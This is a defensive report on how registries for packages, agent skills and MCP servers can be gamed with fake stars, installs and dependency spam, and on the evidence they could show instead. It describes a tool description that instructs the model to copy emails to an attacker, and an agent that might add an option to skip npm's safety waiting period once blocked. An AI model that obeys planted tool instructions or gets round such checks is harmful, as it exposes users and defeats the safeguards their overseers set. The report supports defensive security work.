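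A puzzle test may not stop one computer from posing as many participants. Suppose every participant has to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary phone one minute. A server 1,000 times as fast can solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute and so pass as 1,000 phones. If the participants don't all take the test at the same time, even a slow computer can pass repeatedly under new names.

A registry is a central authority, so it could in principle certify that each person has only one account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes this as the only approach that could completely eliminate such attacks, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check people by hand or in person, which is expensive for a large system. The authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities. Confirming an email address is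 much weaker evidence that an account belongs to a unique person, because one person can have hundreds of addresses.

Most services only make accounts slightly more expensive to create. Traupman, a computer scientist, mentions two ways to do this. One is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, and the other is a calculation that uses up computing time. Attackers will still create accounts if they expect to earn more from each one than it costs to create.

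A better formula for combining stars doesn't solve the problem on its own. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) examines scores that depend only on the pattern of links between participants. Such scores are symmetric, meaning that they stay the same if participants swap names but keep their links. An ordinary star count is symmetric because each star adds one, whoever gives it. Cheng and Friedman proved that every symmetric system of this kind is open to Sybil attack.

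An attacker can copy the whole network. Suppose a registry has 1,000 real accounts, and 800 of them have starred the best-regarded tool. The attacker creates 1,000 accounts and a twin of every tool, then uses the new accounts to reproduce every star on the twins. The real and copied stars now form identical patterns, so a symmetric formula has to give the best-regarded tool and its twin the same score.

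The theorem doesn't account for the cost of making the copy, and 1,000 accounts cost money. A registry also has data beyond the pattern of links, including the time and IP address of each star. The timing exposes sellers who deliver stars in bursts.

The other option is to abandon symmetry and measure everything relative to a few accounts the registry already trusts. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* reports that Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric systems are Sybil-proof. It also revisits a later impossibility result and proves that the result no longer holds under a more rigorous definition of how an attacker benefits. How much protection is possible therefore depends partly on what counts as a successful attack.

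One asymmetric method treats trust like water flowing through pipes. The registry's staff are the source, and each time one account vouches for another, it opens a pipe of limited width. Suppose an attacker has 5,000 accounts that all vouch for one another, but only three pipes lead to them from honest accounts, each carrying one unit. No more than three units can reach the attacker's accounts, even if the attacker creates another 5,000. To gain more trust, the attacker has to fool more honest users into vouching for these accounts or break into more honest accounts.

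An honest developer whom nobody near the source knows also gets no trust. The registry has to choose the source, which gives its staff and their acquaintances a lasting advantage.

### Weighting a star by the account behind it

He and colleagues criticise GitHub for giving every star the same weight. They suggest giving more weight to stars from accounts that are more active or more clearly authentic, or from developers who use the project. They point to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where users earn reputation, and to Yelp, which filters its reviews.

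If a star from a new account counted for 0.01 and one from an established account for 1, buying 5,000 stars from new throwaway accounts would add only 50 to the count. In November 2026, JFrog found a network of fake game cheats with 340,000 stars. All the accounts were less than a month old, so those stars would have counted for 3,400, or about two per repository.

Sellers probably already have accounts that would do better under such a system, since many of the accounts StarScout flagged had long histories and some also uploaded code. If GitHub gave extra weight to stars from developers who use a project, a seller could fill empty repositories with code that imports it.

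Developers who swap stars in chat groups would pass nearly any test for fake accounts, since they are real people with real projects. Giving some accounts' stars more weight also makes those accounts much more valuable to attackers. If a well-known developer's star counts as 100 stars, it may be worth bribing that developer or stealing the account.

### Popularity from dependencies, and the tea packages

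He and colleagues also suggest measuring adoption by a project's position in the network of software dependencies. Creating a link in this network takes more work than giving a star, since a developer has to add the package to another piece of software.

The best-known measure of position is PageRank. Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, describe such rankings as an integral part of internet search. Applied to packages, the score of package *i* is

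*s*(*i*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* Σ *s*(*j*)/*k*(*j*)

Here *N* is the number of packages and *d* is usually 0.85. The sum covers every package *j* that depends on *i*, and *k*(*j*) is the number of packages that *j* depends on. Each package starts with a small score, (1 − *d*)/*N*, and 85% of its total score is shared among the packages it depends on. A link from an important package therefore raises a score more than a link from an obscure one.

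But even an empty package has the small starting score to pass on. If an attacker publishes 10,000 empty packages that all depend on one target, the target's score becomes 1 + 0.85 × 10,000 = 8,501 times the starting score. If the target also depends on all 10,000, some of the score it passes to them comes back, and it reaches about 30,600 times the starting score. This version of PageRank is symmetric, so Cheng and Friedman's result applies to it.

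The tea protocol, which promised to reward open-source projects in cryptocurrency, led people to inflate dependent counts on npm. Veracode's *Digital Detritus* explains that tea analyses the whole dependency network to give each registered project a value called its teaRank. Because publishing on npm is free, people created packages in bulk and made them depend on one another. heise online's *Open Source* describes a package called random-job-selector with over 99,000 dependents, most of which had random-looking names. It in turn depended on packages such as random-drink-selector and random-religion-selector.

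The security company Phylum first reported tea spam on npm in April 2024. Later that year, its report *The Great npm Garbage Patch* cited an earlier estimate that about a quarter of the packages published on npm that spring were connected with tea. According to DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam*, Phylum now estimated that between 613,000 and 667,000 of the 890,000 new packages in six months were tea spam, or around 70%.

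Phylum examined only about 900 of these packages, according to heise online. The range is about as wide as random sampling error alone would make it, so it doesn't account for packages the researchers misjudged. The new estimate also leaves out updates to existing packages, which may explain part of the increase. Tea had not fully launched at the time, so people were flooding npm for tokens that might never be worth anything.

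The spam continued in 2025. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes a search from 24 October to 12 November that year. The packages it found had little or no original code, and some depended on one another in circles, the pattern that raises a PageRank score the most. AWS contrasts its total with the 15,000 packages that another company reported in April 2024, but Phylum's estimate from later that year was at least four times the AWS total.

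AWS calls the packages malicious but acknowledges that they contained no overtly malicious code. Socket, the security company that worked with He and colleagues, says they posed no security threat to developers but polluted the dependency network and made real malware harder to spot. Dependency links proved as easy to fake as downloads once somebody offered a reward for them.

These packages were unusually easy to recognise because publishers had to include a file called tea.yaml, which named a cryptocurrency wallet, to collect a reward. AWS searched for that file. Someone who fakes dependents to promote a malicious tool has no reason to put an identifying file in them.

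Tea's operators later began checking that people owned the projects they registered. This stops someone from claiming a stranger's work, but it doesn't stop the spammers, who owned their packages.

A registry could block this kind of inflation by giving a starting score only to a list of trusted packages. An attacker's 10,000 empty packages would then have no score to pass on. The attacker would need a link from a trusted package, perhaps by offering its maintainers a useful improvement that requires the attacker's code. These scores would still be nearly useless for MCP servers and skills, since few other packages depend on them.

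### Showing the history of a count

A registry could show where a count came from without changing the count. For example, a page might show that 480 of a repository's 500 stars arrived within two days, from accounts with a median age of three days. Anyone could then distinguish that repository from one that collected 500 stars over two years.

A burst of stars does not prove cheating. A project that appears on the front page of a popular news site may gain hundreds of real stars overnight, some from people who have just joined GitHub. Sellers of fake stars can also avoid a burst by delivering them slowly from old accounts. Few agents will open a chart unless told to, so they would need the same information as plain numbers in the search results, such as the number of stars from accounts more than a year old.

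### Discounting stars without notice

Hao He and colleagues also propose shadowbanning, in which GitHub would stop counting stars from suspicious accounts without telling their owners. They say StarScout could supply the list of accounts immediately. If GitHub deletes an account openly, the seller knows at once that it has been caught and can change tactics, whereas a seller who isn't told may keep delivering worthless stars.

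Detection is hard to keep secret if the public count changes. A seller could buy a few stars from a competitor, or use a test repository, and see which accounts still raise the count. If GitHub left the public count alone and ignored suspicious stars only in its rankings, the seller would learn less, but visitors would still see the inflated number. As a compromise, GitHub could correct the public count in batches, weeks later. This would make it harder to tell which behaviour led to detection, but a short malware campaign would be over before the correction.

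GitHub's Trending page may already do something similar. Very few repositories with fake star campaigns reached it, which He and colleagues take as a sign that its algorithm filters out most repositories with only superficial popularity.

The secrecy also harms honest users. If GitHub wrongly discounts someone's account, that person gets no message and has nothing to appeal against. The harm is small if one star disappears, but larger for a new project whose first users are mostly new to GitHub.

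### Penalties and false accusations

Punishing the repository is riskier than ignoring its stars, because anyone can buy stars for someone else's project. Suppose a project has 900 stars and gains another 60 in a month. If a rival bought it 110 more that month, it would exceed all of StarScout's thresholds: more than 50 suspect stars in a month, more than half of that month's new stars, and more than 10% of the total. If GitHub removed or demoted every project that StarScout flagged, the rival could trigger that penalty for $11, at ten cents a star.

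Discounting the bought stars avoids this, because the project keeps its real ones and the rival gains nothing from the $11 spent. A registry could reserve penalties for cases where it has evidence that the owner bought the stars, such as a payment record or accounts that used the owner's network address.

A registry could also use fake stars to decide which repositories to scan for malware first, as He and colleagues recommend. A mistake then wastes some computing time but harms nobody's reputation. GitHub had removed the stars from some malicious repositories but left the repositories online, so linking fake-star detection to malware scanning could help get such repositories removed.

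Companies outside GitHub can warn their own customers. Socket added StarScout's results to its product, which now raises an alert if a customer's software includes a component with a history of fake stars. It raised alerts for 283 of two million software inventories, or about one in 7,000. The number is low because only 229 of the flagged repositories had packages in a registry. An alert is a reason to look at the component again and doesn't mean that it is malicious.

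Most of the flagged repositories with packages probably aren't spam or phishing. Of the 229, He and colleagues classified 22 (9.6%) that way, compared with 31.1% in their sample of other flagged repositories that were still online. Web frameworks (44), blockchain projects (44) and AI projects (36) were all larger groups.

A wrong alert could therefore make an ordinary project lose some of its users. The estimate of about 180 wrongly flagged repositories assumes that 99% of StarScout's flags are correct. At 90%, the figure would be about 1,860. The main evidence for StarScout's accuracy is that GitHub no longer hosts most of the repositories it flagged, but this is little evidence that it was right about the 1,783 that were still online. Those are the repositories that customers are most likely to be using and whose reputations a wrong flag could damage.

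### Whether US law reaches bought stars

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on 21 October 2024, might apply to bought stars. It prohibits selling or buying "fake indicators of social media influence" that can misrepresent someone's influence or importance for a commercial purpose. Sellers and buyers are liable only if they knew or should have known that the indicators were fake.

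The FTC's rule defines an indicator as any metric that the public uses to judge the social media influence of a person or organisation. It lists followers, likes, views and several others as examples, but not stars. The FTC refused a request to make the list exhaustive because it wanted the rule to cover new metrics without an amendment.

There is a good argument that a star fits the definition, since GitHub has followers and public profiles, and people use stars much like likes. A defendant could reply that GitHub is a place to store code and that a star measures interest in a project, not its owner's influence. Download counts fit less well, although they resemble views and plays.

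If stars do qualify, the clearest case is a seller who uses bots to deliver them. A start-up that knowingly buys such stars to impress investors would also be at risk. FTC staff say a business is not liable if a marketing company secretly supplied fake followers, unless there were warning signs. An offer of 500 stars within hours would presumably be a warning sign.

The FTC left rewards for engagement by real people out of the rule, so it probably doesn't cover a company that gives T-shirts to anyone who stars its project. Whether it covers star swaps between real developers is less clear. The FTC also declined to cover metrics that the public can't see, even if they affect a ranking. If a registry hid its install counts but still sorted by them, faking those installs would not break the rule.

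The FTC says that a company that awards a mark of influence by objective criteria is not selling fake indicators, even if somebody deceived it. By the same reasoning, the rule also would not make a registry liable for giving a "trending" label to a tool with bought stars.

The FTC's template for warning letters, *2025 Fake Review Warning Template*, repeats the ban. The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation when the rule came out, according to Sherwood News, and private individuals can't sue under the rule. A fine of that size could deter an American start-up from a $50 purchase, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous criminal who is already breaking more serious laws. The rule would do more for safety if it drove sellers out of business, because criminals and start-ups buy from the same sellers.

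### What registries had adopted by late 2026

Registries have mostly adopted the cheaper repairs.

| Registry | Repair | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| npm | None known for its download count | Raise the count with repeated requests |
| PyPI | Shows no download counts, and shows stars only for a verified repository | Inflate the counts that other sites calculate from PyPI's records |
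| GitHub | Removes some fake accounts and their stars | Buy stars that count in full until GitHub removes them |
| skills.sh | Counts a user's repeated installs only once an hour | Imitate many users, since install reports are anonymous |
| ClawHub | Limits requests, and counts each user or address once an hour per skill | Use many addresses |

ClawHub also partly follows the stricter rules. Its install counts come from logged-in users, and it shows current installs separately from all-time ones. But according to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, ClawHub's search gives a bonus for downloads, which are easier to fake than installs. In March, Silverfort also found a way around ClawHub's hourly limit, using a second function that raised the count without any checks.

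None of the five registries appears to limit a public count to established accounts or to people who have used a tool for a minimum period. Glama can sort MCP servers by their use over the last 30 days, so older bursts of activity don't affect that ranking. The official MCP Registry publishes no popularity counts.

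## Security evidence that registries could show beside popularity

Even a download count that nobody could fake would measure only how much people use a tool. A registry could also show evidence about the tool itself, such as where it was built, what scanners found in it and how long the current version has been public. Attackers can pass some of these checks as easily as they can buy stars, but others take more work or time.

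### Where a package was built

Provenance attestations are signed records of a package's source code and build system. npm began to offer them because users could read a package's contents but had no way to trace those contents back to the original source, according to GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023). npm's *Generating provenance statements* says that a publisher must build the package on a supported cloud service from a public repository to get an attestation. It also warns that provenance does not guarantee the absence of malicious code.

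Trusted publishing, a related safeguard, controls who can upload. The registry accepts a package from a particular build workflow, which receives a new credential for each run. The publisher therefore stores no long-lived secret that a thief could steal (The Hacker News, 2026).

Provenance makes it hard to impersonate a known project, because an attacker can't produce an attestation that names someone else's repository without breaking into that project. But anyone can create a repository and get a genuine attestation for their own malware. Provenance therefore helps a user who knows which repository to expect, but gives very little information about an unknown publisher.

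On 11 May 2026, attackers broke into TanStack, a widely used set of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious package files under its name, all with valid attestations. SLSA (2026), the project behind the specification that npm's attestations follow, explains that the attackers' code reached TanStack's release workflow through a cache shared with a less protected workflow. The code then took the release workflow's credential and used it to publish the files. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow.

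SLSA grades build systems by level. npm's provenance meets Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing signing credentials. According to SLSA, meeting Level 3 would have prevented this attack. A registry could therefore show the level instead of a plain "has provenance" badge. It could also check whether the build succeeded, since both builds that released the malicious packages ended in failure.

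Better isolation doesn't help when an attacker controls the maintainer's account, as happened with the popular package Axios in March 2026. According to the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, trusted publishing would have signed the malicious release as genuine, because the attacker was using the maintainer's logged-in session. npm now offers staged publishing, in which a person must approve each version before it becomes available. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends staged publishing for all automated releases.

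### How a project is run

OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, automatically checks whether a repository follows good security practices, such as reviewing changes and locking dependencies to exact versions. It also looks for workflows that run outsiders' code with special privileges, the kind of mistake that let the attackers into TanStack and that SLSA's levels don't cover. Scorecard scores each check out of 10 and combines the scores into a weighted average.

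An attacker could earn most of these points in an afternoon by configuring a new repository carefully and approving changes from a second account. The check for active maintenance takes longer to pass because the repository must be more than 90 days old, but legitimate new projects fail it too.

Scorecard measures a project's development practices, not whether its code is harmful. Some of those practices may not even predict accidental flaws. Scorecard checks for recent maintenance and a licence, but in Kraishan's census of MCP servers, neither predicted whether a server had a serious weakness after adjusting for stars, size and age.

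### What scanners found

A scan result shows whether one program found anything suspicious in one version of a tool. Scans cost little, so registries can run them on everything. Since July 2026, npm has scanned each new package before anyone can install it, which usually takes about five minutes (GitHub, *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, 2026). It then publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes the change but doubts how much it will catch, since GitHub's existing technology leaves hundreds of malicious packages online each day.

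Different scanners rarely flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub. The scanners were the antivirus service VirusTotal, a static analyser that looks for dangerous code patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and the access it asks for. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. On skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one of five scanners flagged 8,402 of 27,111 skills, but all five flagged only 33.

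ClawHub's own review, ClawScan, uses a language model to weigh the scanners' results and other evidence. It classified 41,743 of the skills as clean, 25,504 as suspicious and 206 as malicious. The table gives a likelihood ratio for each reassuring result, based only on the skills that ClawScan classified as clean or malicious.

| Result | Share of clean skills | Share of malicious skills | Likelihood ratio |
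|---|---|---|---|
| No VirusTotal flag | 95.6% | 27.2% | 3.5 |
| No static-analysis flag | 96.8% | 87.4% | 1.1 |
| No SkillSpector flag | 67.3% | 93.2% | 0.7 |
| No flag from any of the three | 63.4% | 24.3% | 2.6 |

A clear VirusTotal result is fairly good evidence here that a skill is clean, with a higher ratio than any popularity signal in the earlier comparison. A clear SkillSpector result slightly suggests that a skill is malicious. SkillSpector warns about broad access, which many clean skills openly request, while most of the malicious skills had harmful files that it isn't designed to detect. Requiring all three results to be clear works less well than using VirusTotal alone, because SkillSpector rules out many clean skills and hardly any malicious ones.

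The real ratios are probably less favourable. ClawScan received the scanners' results before classifying the skills, so the table partly compares those results with themselves. The table also counts a malicious skill as clean if ClawScan labelled it clean, and leaves it out if ClawScan labelled it suspicious.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub from February to May 2026, after the registry had added VirusTotal and ClawScan scans. It found five harmful skills that users could still download. Three delivered programs that steal data from Macs, and two used people's agents to make money for the publisher. One of the data-stealing skills had a "Pass" label. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so we can't tell from its findings how often the scans fail. Passing several audits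 doesn't prove that a skill is safe either, as the TrojanPony skill on skills.sh showed.

A scan label should include its date, the version of the tool and the name of the scanner. On 3 March 2026, ClawScan rated one skill benign with high confidence, using the model GPT-5-mini (ClawHub (2026)). ClawHub's *Skill Review* later warned that the same skill didn't fully disclose behaviour that could alter security findings. The skill could have changed between the two reviews, or the scanner could have improved, and readers can't tell which from a label that just says "benign".

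Even a correct scan may not cover all the code that eventually runs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a test in which a skill's script relied on an outside package without specifying an exact version, and points out that the package's owner can add malware later without changing the skill's own files. An earlier scan would miss that malware, but a registry could show whether a skill specifies an exact version of everything it loads.

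### Who has read the code

A registry could also record who has reviewed a tool. Mozilla's cargo-vet does this for packages in the programming language Rust. Reviewers record which version they read and which standard it met, such as "safe to run on a developer's computer" or "safe to use in a finished product". Teams can accept reviews from organisations they trust, and cargo-vet reports an error if a project uses a package that has neither an accepted review nor an explicit exemption.

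Reviewers can also record that they read only the changes between two versions. If someone has reviewed all 3,000 lines of version 2.0 and version 2.1 changes 40 of them, the next reviewer only needs to read those 40 and enough surrounding code to understand them.

Recorded reviews are among the hardest evidence to fake because each team chooses whose reviews to accept. Creating 5,000 fake reviewers would therefore achieve nothing. An attacker would have to break into a trusted reviewer's account or fool the reviewer, for example by hiding malicious code in a small update. Recorded reviews are also among the scarcest evidence, and new tools usually have none. Even a trusted reviewer can miss a well-hidden flaw.

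Reviews are more practical for skills than for most software, because many skills are a few pages of text. For widely used skills, a registry could pay for reviews, or a company could publish the reviews its staff already do before approving a skill.

### What changed between versions

The official MCP Registry doesn't store tool definitions, which are the names, descriptions and parameters that a server gives to agents. Kraishan found none in its 72,606 version records.

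Suppose a new version of an email server adds a "copy to" field to its sending tool, and the description includes an instruction for the model to always fill in a certain address. If the registry stored tool definitions, it could show that change on its own. Kraishan proposes that the registry show such changes in a machine-readable form, and that users must consent again if a server moves to a different host.

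The registry could collect tool definitions by running each new version and requesting its list of tools. An attacker could get around this by leaving the definitions alone and changing the code behind them, so that a tool that sends messages also secretly copies them. A remote server could also give the registry one list and users another. The user's agent program could catch this by comparing the list it receives with the registry's.

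About half of the servers with several versions had changed something in their listing, so alerts about every change would soon become tiresome. A registry could send alerts only for changes that matter more, such as a new parameter, a new host or an instruction to the model.

### How long a version has been public

Security companies and researchers find many malicious packages quickly. Tenable says this typically takes a couple of days at most, and recommends waiting three or four days before installing a new package or version. A blog post by insanitybit (2025) quotes an analysis of ten attacks. Eight lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided them, and a 14-day wait would have avoided nine. Because the sample is small, the share of attacks that a seven-day wait would avoid could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, even if these ten are typical.

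A registry can easily show the age of each version, because it already records when each one arrived. An attacker can't buy an earlier date and has to keep the malware unnoticed until the waiting period ends. The waiting period has to restart with every version, since an attacker can publish a harmless package first and add malware later.

npm's installer has had an optional waiting period since February 2026 (Socket (2026)). It is off by default, according to Robert, whereas pnpm, an alternative installer, has made users wait 24 hours by default since April. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined a similar setting in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates. Only 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted it by the end of April 2026, most often with a wait of seven days. Of the 75 adoptions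 made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool, so defaults and prompts may matter more than documentation.

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that the people who wait rely on others to install the malware first and get hacked. Insanitybit adds that we can't tell from past attacks how quickly anyone would discover malware if everybody waited. ActiveState, which sells a rival safeguard, quotes a warning from the security company Datadog that patient attackers may delay their malware until the waiting period ends.

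The objection is weaker where scanners find the attack, because they examine new versions immediately, however long users wait. Nobody seems to have measured what share of attacks are found by scanners rather than victims. Discovery times can also differ widely between registries. In the Paperclip attack in July, a week's wait would have protected users from the attacker's PyPI packages, which researchers found within hours, but not from the skills, which stayed online for weeks.

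Paterson would prefer the registry itself to hold every new version for a few days, as the Debian operating system does for 2 to 10 days before adding a package to its testing edition. Scanners and volunteers could then examine the version, and maintainers could notice a release they hadn't made. A community server for Ruby packages, gem.coop, already lets users opt into a 48-hour delay (Nesbitt, 2026).

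Any waiting period also delays security fixes, so it needs an exception for urgent updates. And it requires a saved copy of the older version, which skills.sh doesn't provide because its installer takes whatever is in the repository at the time. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that skill registries keep permanent copies.

### A listing without a star count

The table shows how a registry could present an invented skill that sorts receipts. The skill appeared nine days ago and has 12 installs.

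| Fact | What the listing shows | What an attacker would need for the same entry |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Controls the web domain in the skill's name | A domain, for a few dollars |
| Origin | Built from a named commit in the publisher's repository | A repository of their own |
| Project practices | Changes need approval; too new for the maintenance check | A second account |
| Contents | One page of instructions and an 80-line script; no outside packages | Malware that fits in very little code |
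| Access | Publisher declares that it reads one folder and doesn't use the internet | A false declaration |
| Scans | Two named scanners found nothing in version 1.0.2 four days ago | Malware that both scanners miss |
| Human review | A named company reviewed version 1.0.1; six lines have changed since | A deceived reviewer, or malware in six lines |
| Age | Version 1.0.2 has been public for five days | Five days without discovery |

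An attacker could produce the first three entries and the declaration about access with almost no effort. They still help a user who recognises the publisher, and they leave a record for investigators if something goes wrong. The human review is the strongest evidence for a user who trusts the company, and the listing shows what remains to be checked. A cautious user could read the six changed lines, then wait two more days to make it a week.

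An agent following the find-skills instructions would be cautious about this skill because it has fewer than 100 installs, but the same rule would not make it cautious about a malicious, unreviewed copy with 1,000 fake installs.

### One score or separate facts

A registry could combine these facts into one number, which would be quicker to read and easy to sort by, but an average can hide a serious problem. For example, if a tool gets 100 on five measures and 0 on a sixth because a scanner found a password stealer, its average is 83.

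Holzbauer and colleagues built a combined score for skills that scanners had flagged. A skill's fit with the surrounding code counted for 70%, and repository features such as age, activity and popularity counted for 30%. The 15 cases that remained suspicious averaged 51.5 for fit, compared with 65.2 overall. They averaged 41.1 for repository features, compared with 42.9 overall, so those features hardly distinguished them. Combining the two scores narrowed the gap from about 14 points to 10. The suspicious cases averaged about 48 on the combined score, which is in the middle category of the researchers' scale rather than the lowest.

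ClawHub shows a skill's risk level separately from its audit status. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the risk level describes how much power a skill has, while the audit status describes how the user should respond to the findings. Koc and colleagues give the example of a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer through an existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawScan rated it clean because the skill openly stated what it did. A single number would make this skill look either dangerous or harmless, when it appears to be an honest tool with access to private notes.

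Few users can check every signature and scan result themselves, so they may still need a summary. SLSA describes one approach, in which a trusted verifier checks all the evidence and signs a single result. This is safer than an average score if the verifier's rules reject any tool with a serious finding, however good its other evidence is.

Agents need the same facts in fixed fields that publishers can't edit, with a separate value for missing evidence. In June 2026, ClawHub's audit page showed "No VirusTotal findings" when it had no vendor results to summarise (ClawHub's *Safety and Operations*). An agent could easily read that message as a clean scan.

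### Enforcement by the harness

Publishing better evidence won't protect users whose agents ignore it. In Shan's trials, agents almost never opened a signature or attestation and never verified one. The harness could instead check the evidence before every installation and require that the version is at least seven days old, that its files exactly match the ones the registry scanned, and that no scanner or reviewer has reported malware.

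Some installers already refuse versions that were published too recently. pnpm gives the reason for the refusal, but npm may report only a general failure, according to JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*, which also lists an option that turns off npm's waiting period for a single installation. An agent trying to complete its task might add that option after the first attempt fails. The harness would therefore have to block the option or ask the user. It would also have to explain the refusal clearly enough that the agent chooses an older version instead of looking for a way around the rule.

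### What registries show in late 2026

Of the main skill and MCP registries, ClawHub shows the most security evidence. Since June 2026, every skill has had a Skill Card that records its publisher, capabilities, origin and ClawScan findings. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies this information itself rather than relying on the publisher's description. Users and agents can also read the card with a command. Koc and colleagues describe signed skills as a proposal that ClawHub had not yet implemented.

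By November, ClawHub's audit pages combined results from SkillSpector and a Tencent scanner with ClawScan's own analysis. The documentation no longer listed VirusTotal among the results, although VirusTotal's clear results had the highest likelihood ratio in the May data. The documentation still advised users to consider downloads and stars along with the audit.

The other registries show less. Glama shows security grades, skills.sh shows partners' audits, Smithery shows a verified mark, and the official MCP Registry shows proof of who controls a server's name. None of them appears to publish recorded human reviews or hold back new versions for several days.
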